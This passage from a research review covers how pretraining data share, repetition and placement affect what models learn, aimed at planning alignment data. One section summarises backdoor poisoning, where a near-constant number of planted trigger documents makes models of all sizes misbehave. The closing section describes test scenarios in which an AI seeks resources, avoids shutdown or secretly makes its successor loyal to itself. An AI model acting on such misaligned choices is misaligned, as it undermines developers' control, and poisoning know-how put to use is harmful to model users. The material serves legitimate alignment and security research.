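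In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe how training could produce this outcome. They trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. A narrow network learned a little about a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it while training on the common ones. A wide network had already learned the common tasks well, so they caused only weak updates and what it learned about the rare task could accumulate. This would explain why 3,000 exposures can leave no trace in a small model. The researchers also added new tasks to the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

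When a skill is rare in natural text, the model size needed to learn it can be much larger. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracked checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models on comparing named entities. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned the task and kept relying on the order in which the entities appeared. The 13-billion-parameter model learned it after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model learned it earlier and better. In a test run with 7 billion parameters, the relevant text would have seemed not to help.

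### How the threshold falls with model size

To measure the threshold frequency, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups much more frequent than others, and gave the biographies a combined share of 1%. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. On logarithmic axes, this threshold fell along a straight line as the models grew, with an exponent of 1.152. The theory had predicted 1.283, because the loss on web text gave a = 0.283. Released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed a similar pattern on questions about real facts, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, although the slope differed between families.

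The theory also suggests making each fact more frequent without raising the source's share of the data. At a 20% share, the 410-million-parameter model scored 0.4% with all 1.28 million biographies. Keeping only half of the biographies, still at a 20% share, raised accuracy to 37%, while keeping 62.5% of them raised it only to 1.2%. The researchers also added short summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies. At the same total share, summaries amounting to 30% of the original tokens increased the number of facts learned about twentyfold. A developer with a fixed amount of alignment data faces a similar choice between teaching many lessons and teaching fewer lessons more often.

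### A near-constant number of planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied documents that an attacker plants in a corpus to make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. Roughly the same number of planted documents caused the misbehavior in all of them, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the two smallest models, the researchers also halved and doubled the amount of ordinary text, and the attack's success still depended on the number of planted documents. They note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the planted documents' smaller share of the corpus.

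This seems to contradict the threshold results, in which the outcome depends on frequency, not exposure count. The following derivation compares the two. It is not from either paper, and no experiment has tested it directly.

If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters N, the threshold share is proportional to 1/N^(a+1). The exposure count at the threshold is this share multiplied by the number of training tokens D. If D grows in proportion to N, the count is proportional to 1/N^a, which falls only slowly. The table shows what a model with ten times as many parameters would need relative to the smaller model.

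| Quantity at the threshold | Measured exponent, 1.152 | Predicted exponent, 1.283 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 7% | 5% |
| Exposure count, same corpus | 7% | 5% |
| Exposure count, 10 times the corpus | 70% | 52% |
| Exposure count, 100 times the corpus | 705% | 521% |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model needs 1,000 documents to learn something. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need 520 to 700 documents. Keeping their share of the training text constant would give it 10,000.

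Over the range that Souly and colleagues tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the threshold share would fall to 2–3% of its original value and the threshold number of documents to 42–63%. They tried only a few document counts, each at least twice the one before, so a decline of this size in the number of documents would have been hard to detect. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found a decline in a related quantity in toy language models, where larger models needed a smaller dose of early exposure to reach 90% of a reference accuracy.

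The two sets of results therefore agree fairly well when the model and the corpus grow together, but disagree when only the corpus grows. Doubling the text then doubles the number of exposures required under the threshold formula, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the same number was enough.

The reason may be the length of training. Souly and colleagues trained on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, and a model at that stage may still have spare capacity. Gu and colleagues trained their 70-million-parameter model on more than 450 tokens per parameter, and on more than 7,000 in the extended run. Recent production models are trained on hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, closer to the conditions under which exposure count failed to help. A fixed number of documents may therefore stop working in a model of the same size trained for much longer.

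### Facts, planted triggers and dispositions

Alignment data is meant to teach dispositions, such as a tendency to accept being switched off, which may follow neither the pattern for invented biographies nor the one for planted documents. Knowing one invented person's birthplace doesn't help a model guess another's, so each biography competes separately for the model's capacity. Planted documents all teach the same rule, so their whole share contributes to learning it. Ordinary text also rarely contains the trigger, so little of the remaining corpus trains the model to respond to it differently.

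Many different documents can teach the same disposition, just as many different examples can teach the same rule. One of Gu and colleagues' other experiments suggests that this helps a lot. They mixed in examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers, which made up about 0.01% of the training tokens. A model with 70 million parameters saw fewer than 3,500 different examples and then solved 60% of new ones. It could not have memorised the answers, since there are 10^60 possible lists. But even this task had thresholds in both model size and share, and finding a maximum is far simpler than weighing obedience against self-preservation. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data.

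Text that teaches a disposition competes with other text in the corpus, including many stories about AI systems that deceive or rebel, whereas a planted trigger has no such competition. Tice and colleagues found that ordinary amounts of these stories already affect alignment. A model might therefore respond to the ratio of alignment documents to all other text about how AI systems behave. That other text grows with the corpus, so keeping the ratio constant would require a constant share of alignment data. This is only a hypothesis, and experiments on planted documents can't test it because their triggers have no comparable competing text.

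The lessons in a collection of alignment data also differ widely in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in such mixed data, although each piece of knowledge can still have its own threshold. As the share rises, lessons would pass their thresholds at different points, so the average score would climb smoothly. Small runs could therefore produce a smooth curve even if the models had missed some lessons completely.

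Studies so far have used very different amounts of alignment data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used 5.12 million tokens of documents meant to teach compassion, about a thousandth of the 5 billion synthetic tokens that Tice and colleagues added. The animal study also illustrates a problem with counting documents. It compared its documents with question-and-answer pairs on similar content, but trained only on the answers in those pairs, so the model learned from just 0.19 million relevant tokens. Studies need to report the number of both tokens and documents, and preferably also the number of distinct lessons.

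### When the documents run out

To keep alignment data at the same share of a growing corpus, a developer must write more documents or reuse old ones. Writing more is cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly 1 billion synthetic tokens, and at that rate the 220 billion tokens that make up 1% of the K2-Horizon corpus would cost about $110,000. Keeping billions of tokens varied is harder, because they all teach a limited set of lessons. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that documents with the same meaning can cause overfitting even if their wording differs.

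Overfitting means that a model keeps getting better at predicting the particular documents it trains on, but not at predicting new ones of the same kind. The loss on new documents equals the loss on the training documents plus the gap between the two. If each part follows a power law in the number of training tokens T, the loss on new documents is

L = C + A/T^u + G × T^w

The second term is the remaining benefit of training, and the last is the gap, which grows with every pass through the collection. The benefit outweighs the gap early in the run but not later, so the loss falls and then rises. With a higher share, the model gets through the collection sooner, so the loss starts rising earlier. The best share for a short run can therefore be too high for a long one.

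Repeating a small collection of text does much less harm when it is mixed with general text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* covers more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, that mixed a small collection, such as 50 million tokens of German, with an unlimited supply of other text. The best number of passes through the small collection reached 15 to 20, whereas earlier work on repeating an entire corpus had led to a rule of thumb of at most four.

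The resulting law gives repeated tokens less and less credit. If U is the number of different tokens in the collection, the number of passes is r = hD/U, and the collection counts as

U_eff = U × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R)))

R is a fitted constant that sets how quickly the value of repetition runs out. The first few passes count almost fully, but the total never exceeds U × (1 + R). The law then adds the other text and puts the sum in place of D in a formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. With the letters changed to match the earlier ones, it is

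L = E + A/N^a + B × N^d/((1 − h)D + tU_eff)^b + gh

The constant t is the value of a token from the collection relative to other text, and gh is a penalty for a high share. Because d is above zero, the factor N^d makes a shortage of effective data harm larger models more. The formula cannot reproduce a loss that rises late in a run, because at a fixed share more training always increases the effective amount of data.

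Even so, accounting for repetition improved decisions considerably. With the version fitted separately at each model size, a developer following the recommended share would typically have wasted 26% of the training tokens, compared with 88% for a law that treats repeated tokens as new. Forecasting a larger model was harder. When the researchers fitted the full law to the smaller models and tested it on the largest, it explained 65% of the variation in loss for German and 73% for mathematics, compared with 59% and 71% for the law that ignored repetition.

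Other scaling laws also tie the effect of repetition to model size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty that grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model capacity to unique data. In *InfoLaw* (2026), the value of repeated text decays at a rate that depends on model size, corpus size and the number of passes.

Repetition can also harm the model more broadly. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes a 344-million-parameter model trained with 10% of its compute on repeated documents. At the most damaging number of repeats, its final loss was no better than that of a model trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. The repetition was therefore as harmful as losing about a third of the compute, whereas the loss would have been only 10% if the repeated documents had had no effect.

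### How the best number of passes changes with model size

Studies disagree even on whether a larger model should repeat a collection more or less often, mainly because they hold different things constant.

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, kept the repeated collection at 100 million tokens and its share at 80% of the training tokens, so more passes also meant longer training. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best number of passes they tried was 48 for a model of 35 million parameters, 32 for 50 million and 24 for 80 million. On mathematics and code, 16 passes beat 8 at 50 million parameters, but 8 beat 16 at 80 million and 520 million. These conditions are very different from those for alignment data, because even with 8 passes the 520-million-parameter model trained on only about two tokens per parameter, and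 four fifths of those came from the repeated collection.

Li and colleagues instead increased both the corpus and the collection in proportion to model size, with more than 100 training tokens per parameter. The best number of passes over the collection then rose slightly with model size. It was about 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text, and hardly changed whether the collection's unique tokens equalled 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget. When they kept the corpus the same for all model sizes, the best number fell as models grew, as in the other studies.

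| Study | Collection | Corpus | Best number of passes in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kanamori | Fixed | Grows with the number of passes | Lower |
| *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* | Fixed | Compared at equal length | Lower |
| Li and colleagues | Grows with the model | Grows with the model | Slightly higher |

A developer who reuses one set of alignment documents in a larger model keeps the collection fixed while the corpus grows. None of these cases matches that exactly, but the German experiments come closest. With 50 million tokens of German, the share needed for the best number of passes fell from 9.5% in the 101-million-parameter model to 1.9% in the 539-million-parameter model. These models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so if both figures refer to complete runs, each corresponds to about 20 passes, or 1 billion tokens of German.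 The best share fell by a factor of five while the number of passes barely changed, much as with the planted documents.

Small runs can narrow the options even when they can't identify the best one. Wang and Kanamori trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters and measured how much the loss for each number of passes exceeded the lowest loss. They extended the trend to larger models and kept the three most promising of the seven options. On medical papers and court cases, those three included the best option at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best option from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 on medical papers and 2.49 on court cases.

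### Matching the number of passes in a small run

A short test run that draws on the full collection repeats it less often than the target run would. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by mixing 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, predicting from a run with a sixteenth of the target tokens gave a share of Wikipedia articles that was 85 percentage points too high. Cutting the collection to a sixteenth as well, so that the number of passes matched, reduced the error to 10 points. Extrapolating from two unmatched runs of different lengths gave an error of 9 points, but used 19% of the target tokens instead of about 6%. All the test runs used the same model size as the target run, so they don't show whether the method works for predicting large models from small ones.

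In an invented example, a target model with 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion tokens, 1% of them from alignment documents. The alignment collection contains 100 million tokens, so the model goes through it 14 times. At the same 1% share, a test run with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens includes 20 million alignment tokens. To keep 14 passes in the test run, the developer must cut the collection from about 135,000 documents to about 1,900.

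Each remaining document then takes up 70 times as large a share of the training tokens as in the target run. But by the threshold formula, a model one-seventieth the size needs a frequency 130 to 230 times as high. If each document taught a separate lesson, matching the number of passes would make up for only part of the difference, and the small model could still miss lessons that the large one would learn.

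## Does the order of pretraining data matter, and can the best position be predicted?

Mixture laws assume that the blend of sources stays the same throughout training, but a developer can also put a fixed amount of valuable text at the start or in the final tenth instead of spreading it evenly. With ordinary data such as code and mathematics, the position affects the result, usually modestly. The best position depends heavily on the learning rate, which developers choose in advance, so it is partly predictable before training.

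### Easy text first

Curriculum learning means presenting training examples in a planned order, traditionally from easy to hard. The idea is that a model learns rare and complex patterns more easily after learning the common ones. Web documents have no difficulty labels, so researchers estimate difficulty from easily computed measures such as readability, vocabulary diversity or how well the text compresses.

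Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models this way, mostly with 500 million parameters and 10 billion tokens. The better curricula matched a shuffled run's best benchmark average, or came within half a per cent of it, in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Most of the advantage came early and in the middle of training, and it often narrowed by the end. It lasted longer when the sorted text was a warm-up. Models trained on sorted text and then on another 10 billion shuffled tokens finished up to 3.5% ahead of the baseline. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters also benefited.

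Some of the gain came from selecting text rather than ordering it. The researchers took the text that a curriculum model had seen up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it. That model beat the random baseline but did worse than the model trained on the same text in sorted order.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) ran much longer tests, training Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. Every run used the same samples, either shuffled or sorted by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by verb variety. They tracked how much the weight adjustments from different batches differed, and how far a few directions came to dominate the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Strong dominance suggests that a small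 model has reached the limit of that layer's capacity.

Up to 60 billion tokens, the orderings looked similar. With further training, models of up to 160 million parameters trained on shuffled data became less stable. Their output layers degenerated sharply and their loss began to rise, while the sorted runs largely avoided the problem. At 410 million parameters the difference had almost disappeared, and a comparison of two orderings at 1 billion showed only small effects. Sorting had mostly protected small models from a fault that larger ones didn't have, so a forecast from the 70-million-parameter runs would have overestimated its benefit for larger models.

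The direction of the ordering also mattered, since reversing the verb ordering removed much of its accuracy advantage. But sorting by a linguistic score also changes when each source appears. The word-frequency ordering, for example, put more code early and more general web text late, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter. Effects on grammar tests were uneven. The verb ordering improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, while the frequency ordering lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers by about 14 points.

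Different texts may be useful at different points in pretraining. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that literary text contributed prominently early on, while scientific and harder-to-predict text contributed more later.

### Saving the best data for the end

The usual argument for placing scarce, high-quality data last is that later updates partly overwrite what a model learned earlier (forgetting), and fewer updates follow data seen near the end of training. Midtraining largely follows this reasoning.

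But developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the best adjustment, and smaller steps let the noise average out. Smaller steps also reduce how much the model learns from each document. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on data sorted by quality, using 1.5-billion-parameter models and 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, ending with the best text clearly beat shuffling. The advantage shrank when the rate fell for longer or to a lower value. The paper's standard schedule ended at 1/300 of the peak rate, so the best documents, which came last, changed the model very little.

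One remedy was to stop decaying the learning rate at about a third of its peak. Another was to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. Combining sorted data, moderate decay and averaging raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data with standard decay. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model trained with a variant of this recipe.

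The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar result for a late change in the mixture. Raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, the same change slightly reduced the score.

### A ranking that reverses

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) most cleanly isolates the interaction between data order and learning rate. The researchers trained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on about 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. They either saved all the mathematics for a final stage with no web text or started it earlier and mixed it with web text. Starting earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout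 the extra training, but saving the mathematics for the end gave a lower loss when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal appeared in a 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parameters process each token.

A simple calculation shows why, assuming that mathematics makes up 10% of the extra training overall. The calculation multiplies the share of mathematics at each moment by the learning rate, as a fraction of its peak, and adds up the products over the period. The results below come from this calculation rather than from measurements.

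| Placement of the mathematics | Constant learning rate | Rate falling linearly to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the last tenth | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 20% of the last half | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 10% throughout | 0.100 | 0.050 |

With a constant learning rate, the total learning rate over the steps that use the data is the same wherever the data is placed. The final stage then has the advantage because its updates can suppress noise from all earlier training. With linear decay, data placed in the final stage gets only a tenth of the total it would get if spread evenly. In the simplified model that the researchers analysed, the final loss depends on this total and on the remaining noise, so the best schedule balances the two.

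The researchers got even better results by keeping the learning rate high when they introduced the mathematics and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the best decay covered the last 10% to 40% of the period containing the special data. When that data was introduced abruptly, the best decay covered the last 40% of the period for the ordinary model and the last 20% for the mixture-of-experts model. The 20% figure held across several run lengths, but a developer couldn't assume that the best figure for one design would suit the other.

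Batch size, the amount of text behind each update, has a similar role because larger batches also average out noise. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out the best position for high-quality data in a simplified regression model, where "high-quality" means less noisy. If batch size and learning rate are constant, the best position is at the end. If batch size grows towards the end in a particular way, every position is equally good.

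The theory led to a midtraining recipe that cuts the batch size when the good data arrives, holds it low, and then raises it. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 108 billion midtraining tokens, this recipe beat a standard schedule with late decay by 1.70 points in average accuracy. On public mathematics and code data, it beat the strongest alternative by 3.27 points in a 600-million-parameter model and by 5.25 points in the larger model. The recipe helped at both sizes, but two models with different architectures are not enough to establish a trend with size.

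### Re-evaluation curves

Instead of testing every position, a developer can ask which parts of its training data a finished model has retained. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, do this in four steps:

1. Train a model on uniformly shuffled data and keep a record of the batches.
2. Take the finished model and, without training it further, measure its loss on each of those batches in their original order.
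3. Plot the loss against the position of the batch in training, averaging over neighbouring batches. This is the training re-evaluation curve.
4. In the next run with the same settings, place the valuable data where the curve is lowest.

The loss on early batches is close to the loss on text the model has never seen, because later updates have erased most of what the model learned specifically from them. The curve then dips at positions where the batches had a more lasting effect on the model. If the model retained every batch equally, the curve would be flat.

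To test whether the dip marks the best position, the researchers trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them from a blend rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run. Under all three schedules, loss on new code was lowest when the blend was in the tenth where the curve was lowest. Placing the blend there also gave a lower loss than spreading it evenly through the run.

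The case against placing the best data last was clearest when the learning rate fell abruptly to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The re-evaluation curve was lowest before the cut and rose afterwards, and the code also helped most before the cut. The final phase can still look like the ideal time for good data, because the ordinary training loss drops quickly after such a cut.

When the learning rate falls smoothly to zero, the curve turns upwards just before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) had already reported this pattern and noted that it might therefore be a mistake to put the best data in the last phase. When the learning rate stayed constant or fell only to a tenth of its peak, models instead fitted the last batches most closely.

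The upturn matters most for small datasets, because they can fit entirely inside it. Bergsma and colleagues use it to explain why late training on mathematics problems helped Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but not the one with 405 billion. For the larger model, that phase lasted 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero.

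They also tested the method on a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished training on 900 billion tokens. They then trained it on 18 billion more tokens, including 1.3 billion with extra mathematics. Placing that text halfway through the extra training gave a lower loss on mathematics than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tried. The effects were small, which is unsurprising because that text made up only 0.14% of the total training. At the highest learning rate, the model was worse at mathematics after the extra training than before it, even with the text placed halfway through.

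### Predicting the curve before training

A developer who has to train the large model to get its curve has saved nothing. Fortunately, most of the curve's shape follows from the settings of AdamW, the optimiser used to train most language models. At each step, AdamW shrinks the parameters slightly, by an amount called the weight decay, and then adds a new update. The finished parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, and the weight of the update at step i is

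c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ sets the strength of the weight decay, and T is the last step. An update has a small weight if the learning rate was low when it happened, or if many later steps have shrunk it. The timescale τ describes how far back the sum effectively reaches, as a fraction of the run:

τ = B/(ηλD)

B is the batch size in tokens, D is the total number of training tokens and η is the peak learning rate. Runs with different batch sizes, learning rates or weight decays had nearly the same curve shape when τ was the same.

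These weights aren't quite enough. An early update can also go out of date as the rest of the model changes around it. Bergsma and colleagues add a discount for this, so the predicted shape, on a scale where 1 means no special retention, is

1 − √c(t) × t^m

where t is the fraction of training completed and c(t) is the weight at that point. A larger m discounts early data more heavily. The researchers found that m follows a power law in τ and in the number of training tokens per parameter.

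The next table applies the formulas to a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, ignoring the short warm-up at the start of a run. The positions are calculated from invented values of m.

| Timescale τ | Largest update weight | Lowest point of curve, m = 1 | Lowest point of curve, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% of the way through | 91% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 79% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 73% | 86% |

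The researchers fitted the power law for m to models with 111 million parameters and used it to predict curves for models with up to 3.3 billion. The power law explained 99% of the variation in m at 111 million parameters and 77% at 3.3 billion, but the predicted and actual curves still had a correlation of about 0.98 across sizes. When timescales and tokens per parameter matched, the curves lined up over a thousandfold range of training compute.

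A small run can easily break that match. Suppose a developer cuts both the parameters and the tokens by a factor of 50 but keeps the batch size, learning rate and weight decay the same. The timescale then grows fiftyfold, for example from 0.01 in the target run to 0.5 in the small one. With m fixed at 1, this moves the predicted best position from 91% to 71% of the way through training. Cutting the batch size by a factor of 50 as well would restore the timescale.

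The curve predicts the best position for the data but not how much placing it there will help. The depth of the curve's dip is a poor guide to that benefit when comparing different optimiser settings, and the dip becomes shallower as tokens per parameter increase. Position may therefore matter less in production models that train on thousands of tokens per parameter, although the placement trials didn't test this. The method also assumes that retention depends only on the text's position and not on what it teaches.

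### Specialised data that arrives too late

The argument for including alignment data early is that networks tend to become harder to change as training goes on, which is called loss of plasticity. If plasticity falls far enough, no amount of data added late can have the effect that the same data would have had earlier.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tested how the timing and share of code in the training data affect a model. The researchers trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, introduced code at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens, and made it 10% to 80% of the text from then on. They then fine-tuned the models on Python and measured the loss on new Python code. An 80% share gave the best result of all when code was introduced early, but was much worse than a 10% share when code was introduced at 105 billion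 tokens.

A larger share of code didn't make up for a late start either. Results got worse as the share rose from 10% starting at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion and 30% at 84 billion, even though the later starts delivered more code. The researchers attribute this to lost plasticity, but their learning rate was also falling along a cosine curve. The last column below weights each code token by the learning rate relative to its peak, calculated on the assumption that the cosine curve ended at zero.

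| Start of code | Share | Code tokens | Tokens weighted by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 10% | 8.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 63 billion | 20% | 13.0 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 84 billion | 30% | 13.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

By this measure the later starts delivered less code, not more, so the learning rate could explain the result even if the models lost no plasticity. It could also explain a related comparison at 160 million parameters. A model trained with a 20% share of code from early on had a loss of 2.134 after fine-tuning, while one that switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens had a loss of 2.219. The second model saw about twice as much code, but less than half as much after weighting.

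Two other experiments avoid this problem. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) used a separate optimiser for its abstract data, so the main learning-rate schedule paused while the model trained on it. Putting this data before language pretraining produced lasting gains in question answering. Inserting it partway through gave smaller gains, and adding it afterwards gave none on average, even at the best learning rate tested.

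The language-model experiments in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up. For the first half of training, models trained on either English or another kind of text, such as code or Finnish. In the second half, they all trained on a mix that was 75% English. Models that had started with other text finished with a substantially higher loss on English at 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In small image-recognition networks, by contrast, the penalty almost vanished as the networks grew. It may have persisted in the language models because the researchers trained the larger ones on more data, so extra size didn't bring as much spare capacity.

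The language result is weaker evidence for lost plasticity than it looks, because the models also saw different amounts of English. Models that started with English saw it for 87.5% of their training, and the others for 37.5%. The researchers say that each phase was long enough for the loss to settle, but the largest model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, little more than one byte per parameter. Some of the penalty could therefore come from less training on English. The penalty shrank when the researchers replaced 30% of the updates throughout training with English from the later phase. This also gave the models more English, but their combined loss on English and the other text improved too.

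### Pretraining on data meant for fine-tuning

Mixing a small specialised collection into pretraining and then fine-tuning on it can work better than the usual practice of saving it for fine-tuning. Tests used 1-billion-parameter models, 200 billion pretraining tokens, and collections of symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs with about 300 million tokens each. Models trained on a collection in both stages reached a lower loss on new text of that kind than models trained on it only in fine-tuning, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For music, early inclusion reached the same final loss with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens.

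Extra training on the collection doesn't obviously explain the difference, since every model could be fine-tuned on it repeatedly for as long as the loss on new text kept falling. Models trained on the collection only during fine-tuning overfitted sooner, with a higher loss on new documents for the same loss on the training documents. Adding general text back into fine-tuning slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap.

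On the music data, the benefit of early inclusion grew as models went from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, unlike the effect in the Pythia runs, which faded. But when there were only 30 million tokens of music, adding them at a 1% share in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including them from the beginning at any share tested. One of those shares, 0.1%, gives the model the same 200 million music tokens, or about seven passes through the collection, so too much repetition can't fully explain why the later start did better.

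These experiments and the midtraining study measured loss after fine-tuning, whereas Bergsma and colleagues' placement trials measured it before fine-tuning. This may explain some of their disagreement about timing, because fine-tuning provides late exposure anyway. Fine-tuning can also change which learning-rate schedule looks best. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained at a constant learning rate, although decay normally gives a lower pretraining loss.

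### Which findings hold across sizes

The shape of the re-evaluation curve has the strongest support across sizes. Other findings cover narrower ranges or change with size.

| Finding | Model sizes tested | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard order speeds up learning | Mainly 500 million, some runs at 1 and 3 billion | Benefit persists |
| Sorted order prevents late instability | 14 million to 1 billion | Mostly gone by 410 million |
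| Decay weakens the benefit of sorting by quality | 1.5 billion | Unknown, one size |
| Best placement reverses with the learning-rate schedule | 630 million, and 3 billion in another design | Appears in both |
| Optimiser settings predict the re-evaluation curve | 111 million to 3.3 billion | Shape stays accurate |
| Data at the curve's low point does most good | 610 million and 3.9 billion | Appears in both, in different set-ups |
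| A larger late share does not make up for lateness | 70 and 160 million, code only | Appears in both |
| Pretraining on fine-tuning data helps | 300 million to 3 billion, music only | Benefit grows |

Only the re-evaluation curve has a formula fitted to small models and checked on larger ones. For the other findings, researchers repeated a comparison at a few model sizes. This can show whether the same option is better at each size, but not how large its advantage will be in a model ten times bigger.

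## How much does alignment data change a model's behaviour?

Experiments on alignment data measure behaviour, whereas those on mixtures and data order mostly measured loss. The effects can be large. For example, Tice and colleagues found that the misalignment rate dropped from 45% to 9%. Much less is known about how the effect depends on the amount of data, because most studies compare a single amount with none. The best results across a range of shares come from a study of toxic text.

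### The main experiment

Tice and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining mix included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would recognise the format of the tests. One version used the unfiltered corpus, and another used the same corpus with most of the text about AI removed. Two more used the unfiltered corpus plus about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, or 1% of the total. The synthetic documents showed AIs taking misaligned actions in one of these versions and aligned actions in the other.

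The test consists of 4,174 scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions, and the misaligned one brings an advantage such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The models responded to every scenario in eight formats, which combined four wordings with both orders of the options.

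The main set has 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts. For each of these questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action in a similar scenario, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table gives the misalignment rates of the base models.

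| Training text | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misalignment documents | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus alignment documents | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus alignment documents | 4% | 4% |

At about 740 tokens per document, the training text contained roughly 2 million tokens on the scenario behind each main-set question, enough that a model could have learned individual answers. But the alignment documents lowered the rate almost as much on the held-out set (34 points) as on the main set (36 points), so the model was also applying what it had learned to new scenarios. The new scenarios had the same author, format and broad topics as the old ones. On personality questionnaires, the alignment documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but made little difference to the five broad traits that psychologists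 usually measure. The effect therefore seems fairly narrow.

Random guessing would give a misalignment rate of 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position, so its rate may partly reflect indecision rather than a preference for misaligned actions. The questions do have clear answers, since GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to answer as a misaligned AI would. A rate of 9% therefore shows a real preference for the aligned action, but the size of the improvement depends on the starting rate, which might be different for a more capable model.

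The misalignment documents had much less effect than the alignment documents, although there were about as many of them. They raised the rate by 6 points on the main set and not at all on the held-out set. This may be because the web already contains many stories about dangerous AIs, so another 1% adds little. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of document raised the main-set rate to 67% when it appeared only in midtraining.

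Each version had only one training run. The published standard errors, of 2 points or less, describe variation between the eight question formats, so a second run with different random starting values might differ by more. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop, but it could more easily explain the 6-point rise from misalignment documents or the 5-point gain from filtering a corpus that already had alignment documents.

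### Adding two effects together

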